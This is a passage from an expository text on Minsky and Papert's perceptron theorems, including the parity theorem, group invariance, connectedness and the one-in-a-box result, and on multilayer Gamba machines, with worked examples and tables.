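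Any function of a few points is a weighted sum of masks on those points. Each pattern that makes the function true can be written as a product, with a factor x for each lit point and 1 − x for each dark one. A figure matches at most one pattern, so the sum of these products equals the function. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only masks. For instance, "x lit and y dark" is x(1 − y) = x − xy.

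Replacing every partial predicate in a vote by its sum of masks and collecting the terms leaves the total unchanged for every figure. No mask has more points than the partial predicate it came from, so a predicate of order k always has a vote that uses only masks of k points or fewer. The empty mask serves as the constant input did in the error-correction rule, so we can subtract the threshold from its weight, and ψ is then true when the sum is above zero.

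For XOR the sum of masks is

x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y = x + y − 2xy.

This equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 at the four corners of the square, so it is positive only when exactly one input is on. XOR therefore has order at most 2, and its order is exactly 2 because no threshold unit can compute it from x and y alone. The term −2xy corresponds to the helper unit z from the first section.

Minsky and Papert also showed that the XOR of a predicate of order a and a predicate of order b has order at most a + b. Suppose the first predicate is true when a sum S₁ is positive and the second when S₂ is positive, with the thresholds adjusted slightly so that neither sum is ever exactly zero. Their XOR is then true exactly when the product S₁S₂ is negative. Multiplying two masks gives the mask of their combined points, so no mask in the product has more than a + b points. Parity, the predicate "an odd number of points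 is lit", is a chain of XORs in which each new point can raise the order by one. The parity theorem settles whether a different vote could avoid this increase.

### Averaging the weights

The main tool is the group invariance theorem: if a predicate has a symmetry, some vote that computes it has weights with the same symmetry.

Take XOR again, and suppose that some α, β and θ compute it, so that αx + βy > θ exactly when only one input is on. Swapping the inputs doesn't change XOR, so αy + βx > θ also holds in exactly the same cases. Averaging the two conditions shows that γ(x + y) > θ in those cases too, where γ is the average of α and β. The left side depends only on the number of inputs that are on. It would have to be at most θ when that number is 0, above θ when it is 1, and at most θ again when it is 2. This is impossible because γ(x + y) is linear in that number, so it can't rise and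 then fall.

The general theorem replaces the swap with a group of rearrangements of the retina's points. Doing any two of them one after the other gives a rearrangement that is also in the group, and each can be undone by one in the group. A predicate is invariant under the group if no rearrangement in it changes the predicate's answer. The proof for masks has four steps.

1. Start with any vote that computes ψ, and call its sum S(X). It is positive when ψ is true of X, and zero or negative otherwise.
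2. Choose a rearrangement g and apply it to the figure before taking the vote. Since ψ is invariant, S(gX) gives the right answer for X too. It is also a vote of the same masks on the original figure, but with the weights passed round among them.
3. Average S(gX) over every g in the group. If ψ is true of X, this is an average of positive numbers, so it is positive. If ψ is false, it is an average of numbers that are zero or negative, so it is zero or negative. The averaged vote therefore also computes ψ.
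4. In the averaged vote, the weight of each mask is the average of the old weights of all the masks that the group can turn it into. Two masks that the group can turn into each other share the same average, so they end up with equal weights.

For example, OR is true when 3x + y > 0.5. Swapping x and y gives x + 3y > 0.5, and averaging the two inequalities gives 2x + 2y > 0.5, which also computes OR.

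The theorem also holds for other partial predicates, as long as every rearrangement in the group turns each one into a member of the collection. Bruce and Easdown (1992), in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*, add a condition missing from the 1967 statement, that the collection must include the empty mask. Without it, the vote's threshold can only be zero.

One consequence concerns perceptrons of order 1, in which each partial predicate depends on a single point. If the group can move any point to any other, all the points end up with equal weights, and the vote only compares the number of lit points with a threshold. So a perceptron of order 1 whose answer never changes when a figure slides across the retina can respond only to the figure's area.

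This requires a retina whose edges wrap round, as Minsky and Papert assumed where necessary. Gordon, in *Extension of the Group Invariance Theorem for Perceptrons*, an honours thesis at the University of Arizona, points out that shifts do not form a group on an ordinary picture, because they can push part of a figure off the edge. This makes a difference even on a row of three points with weights of 1, 1.5 and 1 and a threshold of 2.2. The answer never changes when a figure slides along the row, yet it is 1 for two neighbouring points and 0 for the two end points, which have the same area. Gordon's extension does not cover this case, because it requires every permitted move to keep the predicate's whole support on the retina. Parity avoids the difficulty because its symmetries are permutations of the points, which never move a point off the retina.

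### The parity theorem

Minsky and Papert proved that parity has order |R|, so a perceptron that computes it needs at least one partial predicate that depends on every point of the retina. No predicate can have a higher order, because a single partial predicate that covers the whole retina can compute any predicate.

Permuting the points doesn't change how many are lit, so it doesn't change parity. Suppose that a vote of masks with at most k points each computes parity. Then the average of this vote over all permutations also computes parity. Since a permutation can turn any mask of j points into any other mask of j points, the averaged vote gives the same weight to all masks of the same size. Call the weight of each mask of j points bⱼ, for j from 0 (the empty mask) to k.

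If t points are lit, the number of masks of j points that are true is the number of ways to choose j of the t points, written (t choose j). The whole sum is then

P(t) = b₀ + b₁t + b₂(t choose 2) + … + bₖ(t choose k).

Since (t choose 2) is t(t − 1)/2, (t choose 3) is t(t − 1)(t − 2)/6 and so on, P is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. It depends on the figure only through the number t.

For parity, P(0) must be zero or negative, P(1) positive, P(2) zero or negative, and so on up to P(|R|). Raising the threshold slightly makes every zero value negative without changing any answer. P must then cross zero between each pair of consecutive integers from 0 to |R|, which makes |R| crossings. A polynomial of degree k has at most k zeros, so k is at least |R|.

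The same reasoning gives the order of any predicate that depends only on the number of lit points, because a polynomial of degree k can be made to cross zero at any k chosen places. The order is the number of times the answer changes as points light up one by one. For a retina of five points:

| Predicate | Answer for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 lit points | Order |
|---|---|---|
| More than two points are lit | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
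| Exactly two points are lit | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| An odd number of points is lit | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 5 |

A perceptron can recognise when exactly two points are lit by giving each lit point a weight of 3 and each pair of lit points a weight of −2, with a threshold of 3. One lit point gives 3, two give 6 − 2 = 4, three give 9 − 6 = 3, and any other number gives less, so the total exceeds the threshold only when two are lit. The same weights and threshold work for a retina of any size.

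The parity theorem applies to all partial predicates, even those that compute parity themselves. Suppose a perceptron had a unit for every part of the retina except the whole, each computing the parity of its part. Each unit leaves out at least one point, so no choice of weights and threshold lets the perceptron compute the parity of the whole retina.

If all the partial predicates are masks, parity needs every mask of one or more points. Suppose the mask of some set A is missing. The perceptron must still compute parity on images whose lit points all lie in A. On those images, every mask with a point outside A is off, and the remaining masks all have fewer points than A, so the theorem rules this out. The Mark I's retina had 400 points, so parity on it would need 2⁴⁰⁰ − 1 masks. Its 512 association units would have been enough for nine points, which need 511 masks.

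### Weights that double with every point

With all the masks available, one choice of weights computes parity exactly: 1 for each single point, −2 for each pair, 4 for each set of three, −8 for each set of four, and so on, with a threshold of 0. For three points:

| Lit points | Single points (weight 1) | Pairs (weight −2) | Triple (weight 4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
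| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 − 6 + 4 = 1 |

With a fourth point, the sum is 4 − 12 + 16 − 8 = 0, which continues the pattern. On a 20-point retina, the mask of all 20 points has a weight of −524,288.

Minsky and Papert proved that the weights must grow this way if the machine is to be reliable, meaning that a fixed gap separates the sums for odd and even figures. In Liu's version, the sum is at least 1 for odd figures and at most 0 for even ones. The average weight of the masks with j points is then at least 2ʲ⁻¹ in size, so the weights 1, −2, 4, −8 are the smallest possible.

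The first few cases show why. From the formula for P(t), the averaged weights are

- b₁ = P(1) − P(0), which is at least 1,
- b₂ = P(2) − 2P(1) + P(0), which is at most −2,
- b₃ = P(3) − 3P(2) + 3P(1) − P(0), which is at least 4.

In each line, the odd values all have one sign and the even values the other, so no terms cancel. In the line for b₃, the odd values contribute at least 1 + 3 = 4, and the even values can only add to that. In general, the multipliers of the odd values add up to 2ʲ⁻¹. These are averages, so if masks of the same size have unequal weights, some weights must be larger still.

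A builder can shrink all the weights together, but the gap shrinks with them. With a gap of 0.003 volts, the 11 volts available from the Mark I's knobs would cover the largest weight for 12 points but not for 13. Minsky and Papert concluded that beyond about 20 points, no simple analogue device could store the whole range of weights.

This theorem about weights is narrower than the theorem about order, because it covers only perceptrons that combine masks. Minsky and Papert described a machine that computes parity using weights of only 1 and −1 on the outputs of |R| threshold units, each connected to every point.

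### The cost in training and memory

Large weights take a long time to learn because the error-correction rule changes weights by only 1 at a time. Suppose a perceptron with all the masks starts with weights of zero and learns parity by this rule, which counts a sum of exactly zero as a mistake. When training ends, the sum is at least 1 for every odd figure and at most −1 for every even one. This gap of 2 doubles the bound, so the weight of the mask of the whole retina, whether positive or negative, must have a size of at least 2 to the power of |R|. For two points, the bound is 4, and the XOR run in the section on error correction ended with a weight of −5 on the helper.

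The mask of the whole retina is on only when every point is lit, so its weight changes only when the trainer shows that figure and the machine gets it wrong. On a retina of 20 points, this must happen at least 1,048,576 times, which is 20 times Liu's lower bound on the total number of corrections. A trainer who shows every possible figure in turn reaches the fully lit one once per pass. Training would therefore require about 1.1 trillion figures, which would take about 35,000 years at one figure a second.

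The convergence theorem still holds in this case, but Minsky and Papert argued that it offers no assurance. A real machine has only finitely many weight settings, so it could also find a solution by trying them all. They thought the important question was how much faster a perceptron learns than a machine that searches exhaustively or at random. They proved that for some geometric predicates, convergence time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina.

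The weights also take a lot of memory. At |R| bits each, the 2^|R| weights for 20 points take about 21 million bits, twice as much as a plain list of the even figures. Giving the smaller weights fewer bits brings the total down to roughly the size of the list, but a table with one bit for each possible figure needs only about a million bits. Minsky and Papert (1968), in *Linear Separation and Learning*, a preprint of one of the book's chapters, compare the perceptron with a machine that copies every example into memory. The perceptron's weights sometimes summarise the examples in less space. For parity there is no such summary, so a perceptron trained on masks merely stores the answers in an inconvenient form.

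Parity is typical in this respect. Every predicate can be written as a weighted vote of masks, and there are so many predicates that specifying the weights for a typical one takes about 2 to the power of |R| bits. But parity is unusually easy to describe. A program that reads the points one at a time can compute it by storing only whether the count so far is odd or even, much like the running total in Rosenblatt's example of adding digits.

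### Two assumptions behind the theorem

Pairing up figures gives a shorter proof of the parity theorem and makes its assumptions easier to see. If a partial predicate does not depend on some point p, each figure that lacks p can be paired with the same figure plus p. One figure in each pair has an odd number of points and the other an even number, but the partial predicate has the same value for both. It is therefore true of exactly as many odd figures as even ones.

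If every partial predicate leaves out at least one point, the weighted sums for all the odd figures add up to the same total as those for all the even figures. But to compute parity, the sum must be above θ for each odd figure and θ or less for each even one. Since there are equally many of each, the odd total would have to be larger, so no weighted vote of these predicates can compute parity. This extends the midpoint argument about XOR from the four corners of a square to the 2^|R| corners that represent all the figures.

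The proof assumes that every partial predicate leaves out at least one point, because a predicate that covered the whole retina could compute parity by itself. This assumption was realistic for the Mark I, where a fully wired association unit had at most 30 connections. By the theorem, no training could have taught such a machine the parity of 31 points, even with unlimited association units. The assumption was less realistic for Minos, since each of its photographic masks could cover the entire picture.

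The proof also assumes that the machine combines the partial predicates only by comparing their weighted sum with a threshold. If the last step were XOR, two partial predicates would be enough, one for the parity of each half of the retina. Each would still be true of as many odd figures as even ones, but XOR depends on both values jointly, and a thresholded weighted sum cannot compute it. The proof does not involve learning or random wiring.

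The theorem rules out a perfect parity machine without a mask of the whole retina, but not a nearly perfect one. If masks of one, two, three and more points have weights 1, −2, 4 and so on, leaving out only the whole-retina mask gives a wrong answer for just one figure, the fully lit one. This is of little practical use, because the machine still needs all the other masks and nearly all of the large weights. If masks have at most k points and those of equal size have equal weights, the machine can be right for k + 1 neighbouring counts of lit points, but it is then wrong at every second count outside that range.

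The pairing argument is designed for parity, but averaging works for any predicate with enough symmetry. Theoretical computer scientists still use averaging, which *The Approximate Degree of DNF and CNF Formulas* (2022) introduces as Minsky and Papert's "symmetrization argument". Minsky and Papert noted that parity is about counting and is not really a geometric property. It interested them partly as a tool for analysing predicates about shape, above all whether a figure is in one piece.

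## Connectedness, and what limited perceptrons can still recognise

Minsky and Papert worked out the order of many predicates about shape. They mainly wanted to know whether each predicate has bounded order, meaning that some fixed k is enough for a retina of any size. Several properties that look difficult have bounded order, but connectedness (whether the figure is in one piece) does not.

### What a few points at a time can settle

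A figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. To test for this, a perceptron can have one partial predicate for every three points p, q and r on a line, with q between the other two. The predicate is true when p and r are lit and q is dark. If every partial predicate has a weight of −1 and the threshold is −1, the sum exceeds the threshold only when the figure is convex. Each partial predicate depends on only three points, so convexity has order at most 3.

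The same method works for a complete circle. Any three points not in a line determine a circle, so the perceptron needs a partial predicate for every four points on a common circle, which is true when three are lit and the other is dark. A figure with no such fault contains the whole of any circle that passes through three of its points. Each partial predicate depends on four points, so the order is at most 4. The test also accepts a few figures that are not circles, such as a straight line or an empty retina.

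Recognising exactly M lit points takes only order 2, whatever M is. The weights of 3 and −2 that worked for two points become 2M − 1 for each lit point and −2 for each pair. If t points are lit, the sum is

(2M − 1)t − t(t − 1) = M² − (t − M)².

This equals M² when t = M and is at least 1 lower for any other count, so it exceeds a threshold of M² − 1 only when t = M.

Recognising hollow squares requires only order 3, although comparing the lengths of the sides seems to require looking at four corners. Symmetry about a given axis has order 2, because a figure is asymmetric if any lit point has a dark mirror image. Minsky and Papert thought the order was almost certainly unbounded if the axis could be any line in the plane.

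A low order doesn't make a predicate practical to compute, and Minsky and Papert gave three warnings. First, the constructions above can need roughly |R|ᵏ partial predicates. For the 400 points of the Mark I's retina, that is 64 million when k is 3 and about 26 billion when k is 4, although the tests for convexity and circles use only the combinations that lie on a common line or circle. Second, the sums must be very accurate. To recognise exactly 200 lit points out of 400, the machine adds 200 contributions of 399 and 19,900 contributions of −2. The total is 40,000 if the count is right and 39,999 if it is off by one. Random errors in the individual terms add up roughly as the square root of their number, so with |R|⁴ terms the error grows as |R|². Third, a slight change in the definition of a pattern can make it unrecognisable to a machine of this kind, and they said that low-order recognition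 often has the character of a "trick".

Low order also limits a perceptron whose answer must not depend on where the figure is. By the group invariance theorem, such a perceptron of order 2 can use only the number of lit points and the number of pairs of lit points at each distance and direction from each other. Rotating a figure by 180 degrees changes none of these numbers, so the perceptron cannot tell a 6 from a 9 that is exactly a 6 turned upside down.

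### One in a box

The proof about connectedness starts with the predicate "every box contains at least one lit point", on a retina with m separate boxes of 4m² points each. By the one-in-a-box theorem, this predicate has order at least m.

Rearranging the points within a box does not change whether the box is empty. So, by the averaging argument used for parity, if a perceptron of order k computes the predicate, then so does one whose sum depends only on the number of lit points in each box. If xᵢ is the number of lit points in box i, this sum is a polynomial of degree at most k in x₁, x₂, …, xₘ. It is positive when every xᵢ is at least 1, and zero or negative when any xᵢ is 0.

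Parity involved a single count, which could rise from 0 to |R| while the answer changed at every step. Here there are m counts, so Minsky and Papert chose a path through them along which the answer also changes at every step. They set xᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))² and let t run from 0 to 2m. For three boxes, the counts are:

| t | Lit points in box 1 | Lit points in box 2 | Lit points in box 3 | Every box occupied? |
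|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 25 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 16 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | no |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 0 | no |
| 6 | 25 | 9 | 1 | yes |

The answer changes six times as t increases, so the polynomial must cross zero six times, and its degree in t must be at least 6. Each xᵢ is a square, so the substitution at most doubles the degree, and the original degree k is at least 3. With m boxes there are 2m changes, so 2k ≥ 2m, and therefore k ≥ m. The boxes must be fairly large because the counts along the path go up to (2m − 1)².

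If the boxes fill the whole retina, |R| is 4m³, so the order is at least the cube root of |R|/4. Complexity theorists still cite this result. *Hardness Amplification and the Approximate Degree of Constant-Depth Circuits* (2013) restates it in terms of polynomials, saying that the degree of a polynomial in n inputs must grow at least as fast as n^(1/3) just to have the right sign.

### From boxes to connectedness

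Minsky and Papert treated the retina as a chessboard and counted two squares as adjacent if they share an edge. A figure is connected if one can walk between any two of its squares through adjacent squares of the figure.

A grid has 2m + 1 rows of 4m² squares each. Every square in the odd-numbered rows is lit, and any squares in the even-numbered rows may be lit. A lit square in an even-numbered row connects the full rows above and below it. The lit squares form a connected figure exactly when every even-numbered row contains at least one lit square.

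So if the odd rows are always lit and everything outside the array is always dark, any perceptron that recognises connectedness also solves the one-in-a-box problem. Fixing these inputs can't raise the order, because each partial predicate then depends on no more free points than before. The order of connectedness is therefore at least m. A large enough retina has room for any m, so no fixed order is enough to recognise connectedness on retinas of every size.

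### Two figures that an order-2 machine confuses

The argument is easiest to check on a small array with seven rows of four squares. The odd rows are full, and the three even rows are the boxes. Compare two ways of filling them:

| | Figure A | Figure B |
|---|---|---|
| Lit squares in the three even rows | 4, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Lit squares in total | 6 | 6 |
| Pairs within a row | 6 + 0 + 0 = 6 | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 |
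| Pairs in different rows | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 | 9 + 0 + 0 = 9 |
| In one piece? | yes | no |

Suppose an order-2 perceptron gives one weight to every square in the even rows, a second to every pair of squares within a row and a third to every pair in different rows. It computes the same sum for both figures, so it gets one of them wrong.

A perceptron with unequal weights might tell A and B apart, but it would also have to be right about every other figure in the array. Rearranging the squares within an even row, or exchanging two even rows, never changes whether a figure is in one piece. Combining these moves gives 82,944 rearrangements. If an order-2 perceptron were right about every figure, averaging its weights over these rearrangements would give an equal-weight perceptron of the kind just described that was also right about every figure. That perceptron cannot be right about both A and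 B, so no order-2 perceptron can recognise connectedness even on this array of 28 squares. Masks that include squares from the odd rows do not help, because those squares are always lit.

Order 2 is enough when each row has only three squares. Each lit square in an even row gets a weight of 3, each pair of lit squares in the same even row gets a weight of −2, and the threshold is 8. A row with one, two or three lit squares then contributes 3, 4 or 3, so three occupied rows give at least 9, while two give at most 8. The scheme fails when a row can have four lit squares, because such a row contributes 12 − 12 = 0, the same as an empty row.

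### How fast the order grows

The array in the proof has about 8m³ squares, so the theorem shows only that the order grows at least as fast as the cube root of |R|. This bound hardly limits the machines of the time. An association unit in the Mark I could have up to 30 connections, and the theorem rules out a perceptron of order 30 only once m reaches 31. The array then has 63 rows of 3,844 squares, more than 240,000 in total.

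Minsky and Papert suspected that the true order was much higher, because connectedness can be made to depend on parity. Suppose two wires run side by side through a row of switches, each of which either lets the wires go straight on or crosses them over. At the far end, whichever wire is on top returns to the upper starting position, and the other returns to the lower one. An even number of crossings produces two separate loops, and an odd number produces a single loop. A perceptron that recognises connectedness would therefore compute the parity of the switches, so its order is at least the number of switches. Each switch takes up a fixed number of squares, which makes the order proportional to |R|.

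The construction fails on a flat picture, where two wires that cross also touch. It works in three dimensions, and on a retina whose opposite edges join up, like the surface of a ring. For one family of such retinas, Minsky and Papert found an order of |R|/12. They wrote that on a 100 by 100 retina with joined edges, some partial predicates must each depend on many hundreds of points, and that predicates of that size can hardly be called local.

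Minsky and Papert said in a note added to their 1967 paper at the proof stage that they had raised the lower bound on the order for flat pictures from |R|^(1/3) to |R|^(1/2). Jan Mycielski, reviewing the book in *Book Reviews* (1972), stated the result for a square retina of n by n points, where the order is at least some constant times n. He called the proof "quite delicate". Nobody knew then whether the order must grow as n².

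The book also includes a theorem by Michael Paterson that explains why connectedness is hard. The Euler number of a figure is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. It equals the number of lit squares, minus the number of adjacent lit pairs, plus the number of fully lit 2 by 2 blocks. This is a sum of masks of at most four points, as Liu notes, so a perceptron of order 4 can compare the Euler number with a threshold. Paterson proved that if a low-order perceptron's answer depends only on how the pieces and holes of a figure fit together, and not on size or shape, then it depends only on the Euler number (for figures with at least one lit point).

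A solid 3 by 3 figure has 9 squares, 12 adjacent pairs and 4 blocks of 2 by 2, so its Euler number is 9 − 12 + 4 = 1. If you move the middle square somewhere else on its own, the figure has 9 squares, 8 adjacent pairs and no blocks, so its Euler number is 9 − 8 + 0 = 1. The first figure is in one piece and the second is in two, but the second also has a hole, which cancels out the extra piece. If none of the figures has a hole, the Euler number is the number of pieces, and a perceptron of order 4 can recognise connectedness perfectly.

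### Machines that see only small patches

If the patches are limited in width rather than number of points, as in Minsky and Papert's first attempt, a partial predicate can depend on every point in its patch, but no patch is wide enough to cover a whole figure. The proof that such a machine cannot recognise connectedness is short.

Draw three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle bar either to the top bar or to the bottom one:

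| Left end joins middle bar to | Right end joins middle bar to | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| top | top | 2 |
| bottom | top | 1 |
| top | bottom | 1 |
| bottom | bottom | 2 |

If the bars are much longer than a patch is wide, no partial predicate covers both ends. With both strokes at the top, the figure is in two pieces, so the weighted sum must be at or below the threshold. Moving only the left stroke to the bottom puts the figure in one piece, so the partial predicates near the left end must raise the sum above the threshold. Moving only the right stroke must do the same through the partial predicates near the right end. Moving both strokes produces both increases, because neither group of partial predicates depends on the other end. The sum is then higher still, and the machine classifies a figure in two pieces as connected. The two ends correspond to the two inputs in XOR.

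The same reasoning shows that a patch-limited machine cannot recognise a figure of exactly one lit point. One point anywhere must raise the sum above the threshold, so two points far apart raise it further, and the machine wrongly accepts them too. A perceptron of order 2 can recognise such a figure, because the pairs of points it examines may be any distance apart.

But a patch-limited machine can recognise a triangle in any position. It gives a weight of 1 to every patch that contains a corner, and a very large penalty to every patch that contains anything other than blank space, a straight edge, solid black or a corner. A figure with at most three corners and no loose ends must be a triangle, unless the retina is blank. The machine can recognise rectangles in the same way by counting right-angled corners. The method doesn't work for squares, because no patch can compare the lengths of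 two distant sides.

### Two easy questions that combine into a hard one

The XOR of two predicates of order 1 has order at most 2, as the previous section showed. Surprisingly, the AND or OR of two such predicates can have unbounded order, by the AND/OR theorem.

Minsky and Papert divided the retina into three equal parts, A, B and C. "More points are lit in A than in C" has order 1, since a perceptron can give each point in A a weight of 1 and each point in C a weight of −1. "More points are lit in B than in C" has order 1 for the same reason. But no fixed order is enough to decide whether both are true.

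In outline, averaging turns the perceptron's sum into a polynomial in the numbers of lit points in the three parts. If the same order were enough for retinas of every size, a single polynomial would have to work, at least approximately, for counts of any size. Let a be A's lead over C, and b be B's lead over C, and plot them on two axes. The polynomial must be positive in the quarter of the plane where a and b are both positive, and zero or negative in the other three quarters. Its sign must therefore change across the vertical axis above the origin. But a polynomial that is zero along half of a straight line is zero along all of it, and if its sign changes across one half, it changes across the other half too. Below the origin, the polynomial is supposed to be zero or negative on both sides of the axis. No polynomial can do this. (The full proof takes more care, because the counts are whole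 numbers.)

The proof had a gap for more than 20 years. Minsky and Papert claimed that there are pairs of predicates whose AND and OR both have high order. According to Bruce and Easdown, Minsky and Papert's argument gives one pair for AND and a similar argument gives one for OR, but nothing guarantees that a single pair works for both. Bruce and Easdown repaired the proof and showed that the claim was correct, using simpler predicates that are each true when more than half of one box of points is lit. For any given order, "both boxes are more than half lit" and "at least one box is more than half lit" both exceed it if the two boxes are large enough. They proved the same for any number of these predicates, one per box, joined in a chain by any mix of ANDs and ORs.

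Success on two properties separately is therefore no evidence that the same kind of machine can recognise their combination. This also helps to explain Rosenblatt's difficulty with cluttered scenes. According to Liu, the book shows that "the figure is a horizontal line across the retina" has order 2, but "the figure contains a horizontal line across the retina", with other things allowed around it, has unbounded order. The unbounded order follows from the one-in-a-box theorem. If each row is a box, a picture contains no complete line exactly when every row has at least one dark point, which is the one-in-a-box predicate with light and dark exchanged. Exchanging them does not change the order.

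### Deciding connectedness with two remembered positions

A program that works one step at a time can easily determine whether a figure is connected. Minsky and Papert's program scans the squares of the retina column by column and needs to store only two positions, the square it has reached and a second square that it uses to trace edges. It assumes that the figure has regular outlines and does not touch the edge of the retina.

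1. Find the first lit square. If there is none, the retina is blank.
2. Continue through the squares in order. Skip every dark square, and every lit square whose predecessor was also lit, since it belongs to the same piece as its predecessor.
3. When a lit square follows a dark one, leave the first marker there and follow the outline of the figure with the second.
4. If the second marker reaches a square that comes earlier in the order, the new square belongs to a piece that the program has already met. Return to step 2.
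5. If the second marker gets back to the first without meeting an earlier square, the program has found a new piece, so the figure is disconnected.
6. If the program reaches the end of the retina, the figure is connected.

The program handles holes correctly. A lit square just beyond a hole lies on the hole's edge, and following this edge leads back to squares on the near side, which come earlier in the order.

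For a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, each position takes 20 binary digits, so the program needs about 40 binary digits of memory in total. While tracing, it checks each point at most three times. Testing for convexity requires remembering only one position.

Minsky and Papert also considered a machine with less memory, a robot that moves about on the picture but has only a fixed number of internal states, so it cannot store a position on a large retina. They conjectured that this robot could not decide connectedness, but they could not prove it. *Two-dimensional connected pictures are not recognizable by finite-state acceptors* proved the conjecture in 1993, though Liu still believed in 2023 that the question was open.

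The robot can do the task if it has a single pebble that it can put down and pick up again. *Pebble, Pushdown, and Parallel-Sequential Picture Acceptors* (Rosenfeld, 1978) gives the method. The robot first checks that no blank row separates two rows with lit squares. Then it goes through each row, leaves the pebble at the end of a run of lit squares, and walks round the edge of the figure to see whether it can reach the start of the next run. It compares neighbouring rows in a similar way. The method again uses two positions, the robot's and the pebble's.

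### Parallel and serial

Minsky and Papert concluded that connectedness has an "inherently serial character". A serial program can use the result of one step to decide what to look at next, as when it follows an edge. In the book they stressed that a perceptron cannot do this and must compute every partial predicate for every picture, though only a tiny fraction may matter for a particular decision. They wanted a general theory of how much extra computation a given gain in speed requires, and offered the perceptron as a first case simple enough to analyse.

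The theorems support this for perceptrons, but they don't show that parallel machines in general are bad at connectedness. *Recognition of Topological Invariants by Iterative Arrays* (Beyer, 1969), a thesis that Papert supervised with Minsky on the committee, appeared in the same year as the book. It studied a grid of identical simple machines, one for each square of the picture. At each clock tick, every machine updates its state based on its own state and those of its four nearest neighbours. Beyer proved that the grid can decide connectedness in a time proportional to the perimeter of the picture. For a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, the perimeter is 4,000, whereas a serial program has to visit a million squares. Each machine takes input from even less of the picture than a perceptron's partial predicates do, but it acts many times, so information can cross the picture before the grid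 gives its answer.

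## What the 1969 book said about machines with more layers

Beyer's grid avoids the perceptron's limits because its units act many times. Another way to avoid them is to add layers of threshold units. Minsky and Papert gave constructions and conjectures about such machines but proved no limits on them. Their impossibility proofs all concern a single weighted vote over partial predicates that each depend on only part of the retina.

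### Gamba machines

The simplest machine with an extra layer is named after Augusto Gamba, an Italian physicist who built several around 1960. Light from a picture passed through a set of random masks, and a photocell behind each mask fired if enough light came through. A weighted vote of the photocells gave the answer. Each photocell acts as a threshold unit and, unlike the Mark I's association units, can take input from the whole retina. In their 1967 paper, Minsky and Papert studied the general form, in which threshold units with any weights feed one more threshold unit. Widrow's Madaline also has this form, but the rule for its final vote is fixed.

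A Gamba machine can compute parity with one inner unit for each point of the retina R. Every inner unit gives each point a weight of 1, so its sum is the number of lit points. The units differ only in their thresholds, which are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to |R| − 1. If t points are lit, the first t units fire. The outer unit gives the inner units weights of 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, so its sum is 1 when t is odd and 0 when t is even. With a threshold of 0, it fires only when t is odd.

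For XOR the machine needs two inner units, which compute OR and AND:

| x | y | First unit: x + y > 0 | Second unit: x + y > 1 | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without the inner thresholds, both inner units would pass on x + y, and the outer sum would be zero for every input. In general, a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so the machine would be equivalent to a single threshold unit.

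The same method works for any predicate that depends only on the number of lit points. The outer weight on each inner unit is the change in the answer when the number of lit points passes that unit's threshold. Units with a weight of zero are unnecessary. "Exactly two points are lit" takes two inner units, with thresholds of 1 and 2.

Other predicates that a low-order perceptron cannot compute are just as easy for a Gamba machine. Two inner units can check whether part A and part B of the retina each have more lit points than part C, the example that Minsky and Papert used for the AND/OR theorem. For the one-in-a-box problem with m boxes, m inner units are enough. Each fires if its box contains a lit point, and the outer unit fires if all of them do. Three inner units can therefore classify every figure in the 28-square array, which no order-2 perceptron can do. The proof about connectedness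 relies on the one-in-a-box theorem, so it does not carry over to Gamba machines.

Order is no longer a useful measure for a Gamba machine, because it limits how many points each unit may depend on, and here every unit may depend on all of them. A theorem would have to limit the number of inner units instead, and Minsky and Papert had found no way to apply their averaging method to the inner weights. The three-unit net for XOR in the first section shows the problem. One inner unit computes "x and not y" with weights of 1 and −1, and the other computes "y and not x" with weights of −1 and 1. Swapping x and y leaves XOR unchanged, but averaging the two sets of weights gives zeros, and a net with those weights never fires.

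### Rosenblatt's theorem about any classification

Rosenblatt's 1962 theorem seems to contradict the parity theorem. He showed that for any classification of on-off pictures, some elementary perceptron can produce it. An elementary perceptron, as he called it, has one layer of association units and one response unit. In the proof, each possible picture has its own association unit, with an excitatory connection to every point lit in that picture, an inhibitory connection to every dark point, and a threshold that only an exact match can reach. Exactly one association unit then fires for each picture, and its weight can be positive or negative as the classification requires.

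This does not contradict the parity theorem, because each of these units is connected to the whole retina and the theorem excludes only machines in which no unit is. Minsky and Papert had proved that a vote over all the masks can compute any predicate, and that construction also needs a number of units that doubles with each extra point. In the book's introduction, they acknowledged that a perceptron could in principle have every predicate in its repertoire, but said that its set of partial predicates would have to be "astronomically large".

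Parity shows how much the choice of units matters:

| Points on the retina | Masks needed | Units needed, one per odd figure | Inner units in the Gamba machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 511 | 256 | 9 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 524,288 | 20 |
| 400 | 2⁴⁰⁰ − 1 | 2³⁹⁹ | 400 |

For a 400-point retina like the Mark I's, the Gamba machine would need fewer units than the Mark I's 512. But it would need 160,000 connections to the retina, about ten times as many as the Mark I's patch panel allowed.

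Learning also becomes easy if a designer supplies these inner units and trains only the outer weights. For 20 points, the convergence theorem then guarantees at most 1,701 corrections. With masks, the fully lit figure alone requires more than a million corrections. This agrees with the book's introduction, where Minsky and Papert wrote that adjusting weights can be practical and valuable when the partial predicates suit the task. They objected to giving a hard problem to a general-purpose perceptron not designed for it. The open question was whether a machine could find suitable inner units by itself.

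### Three statements, 1967 to 1971

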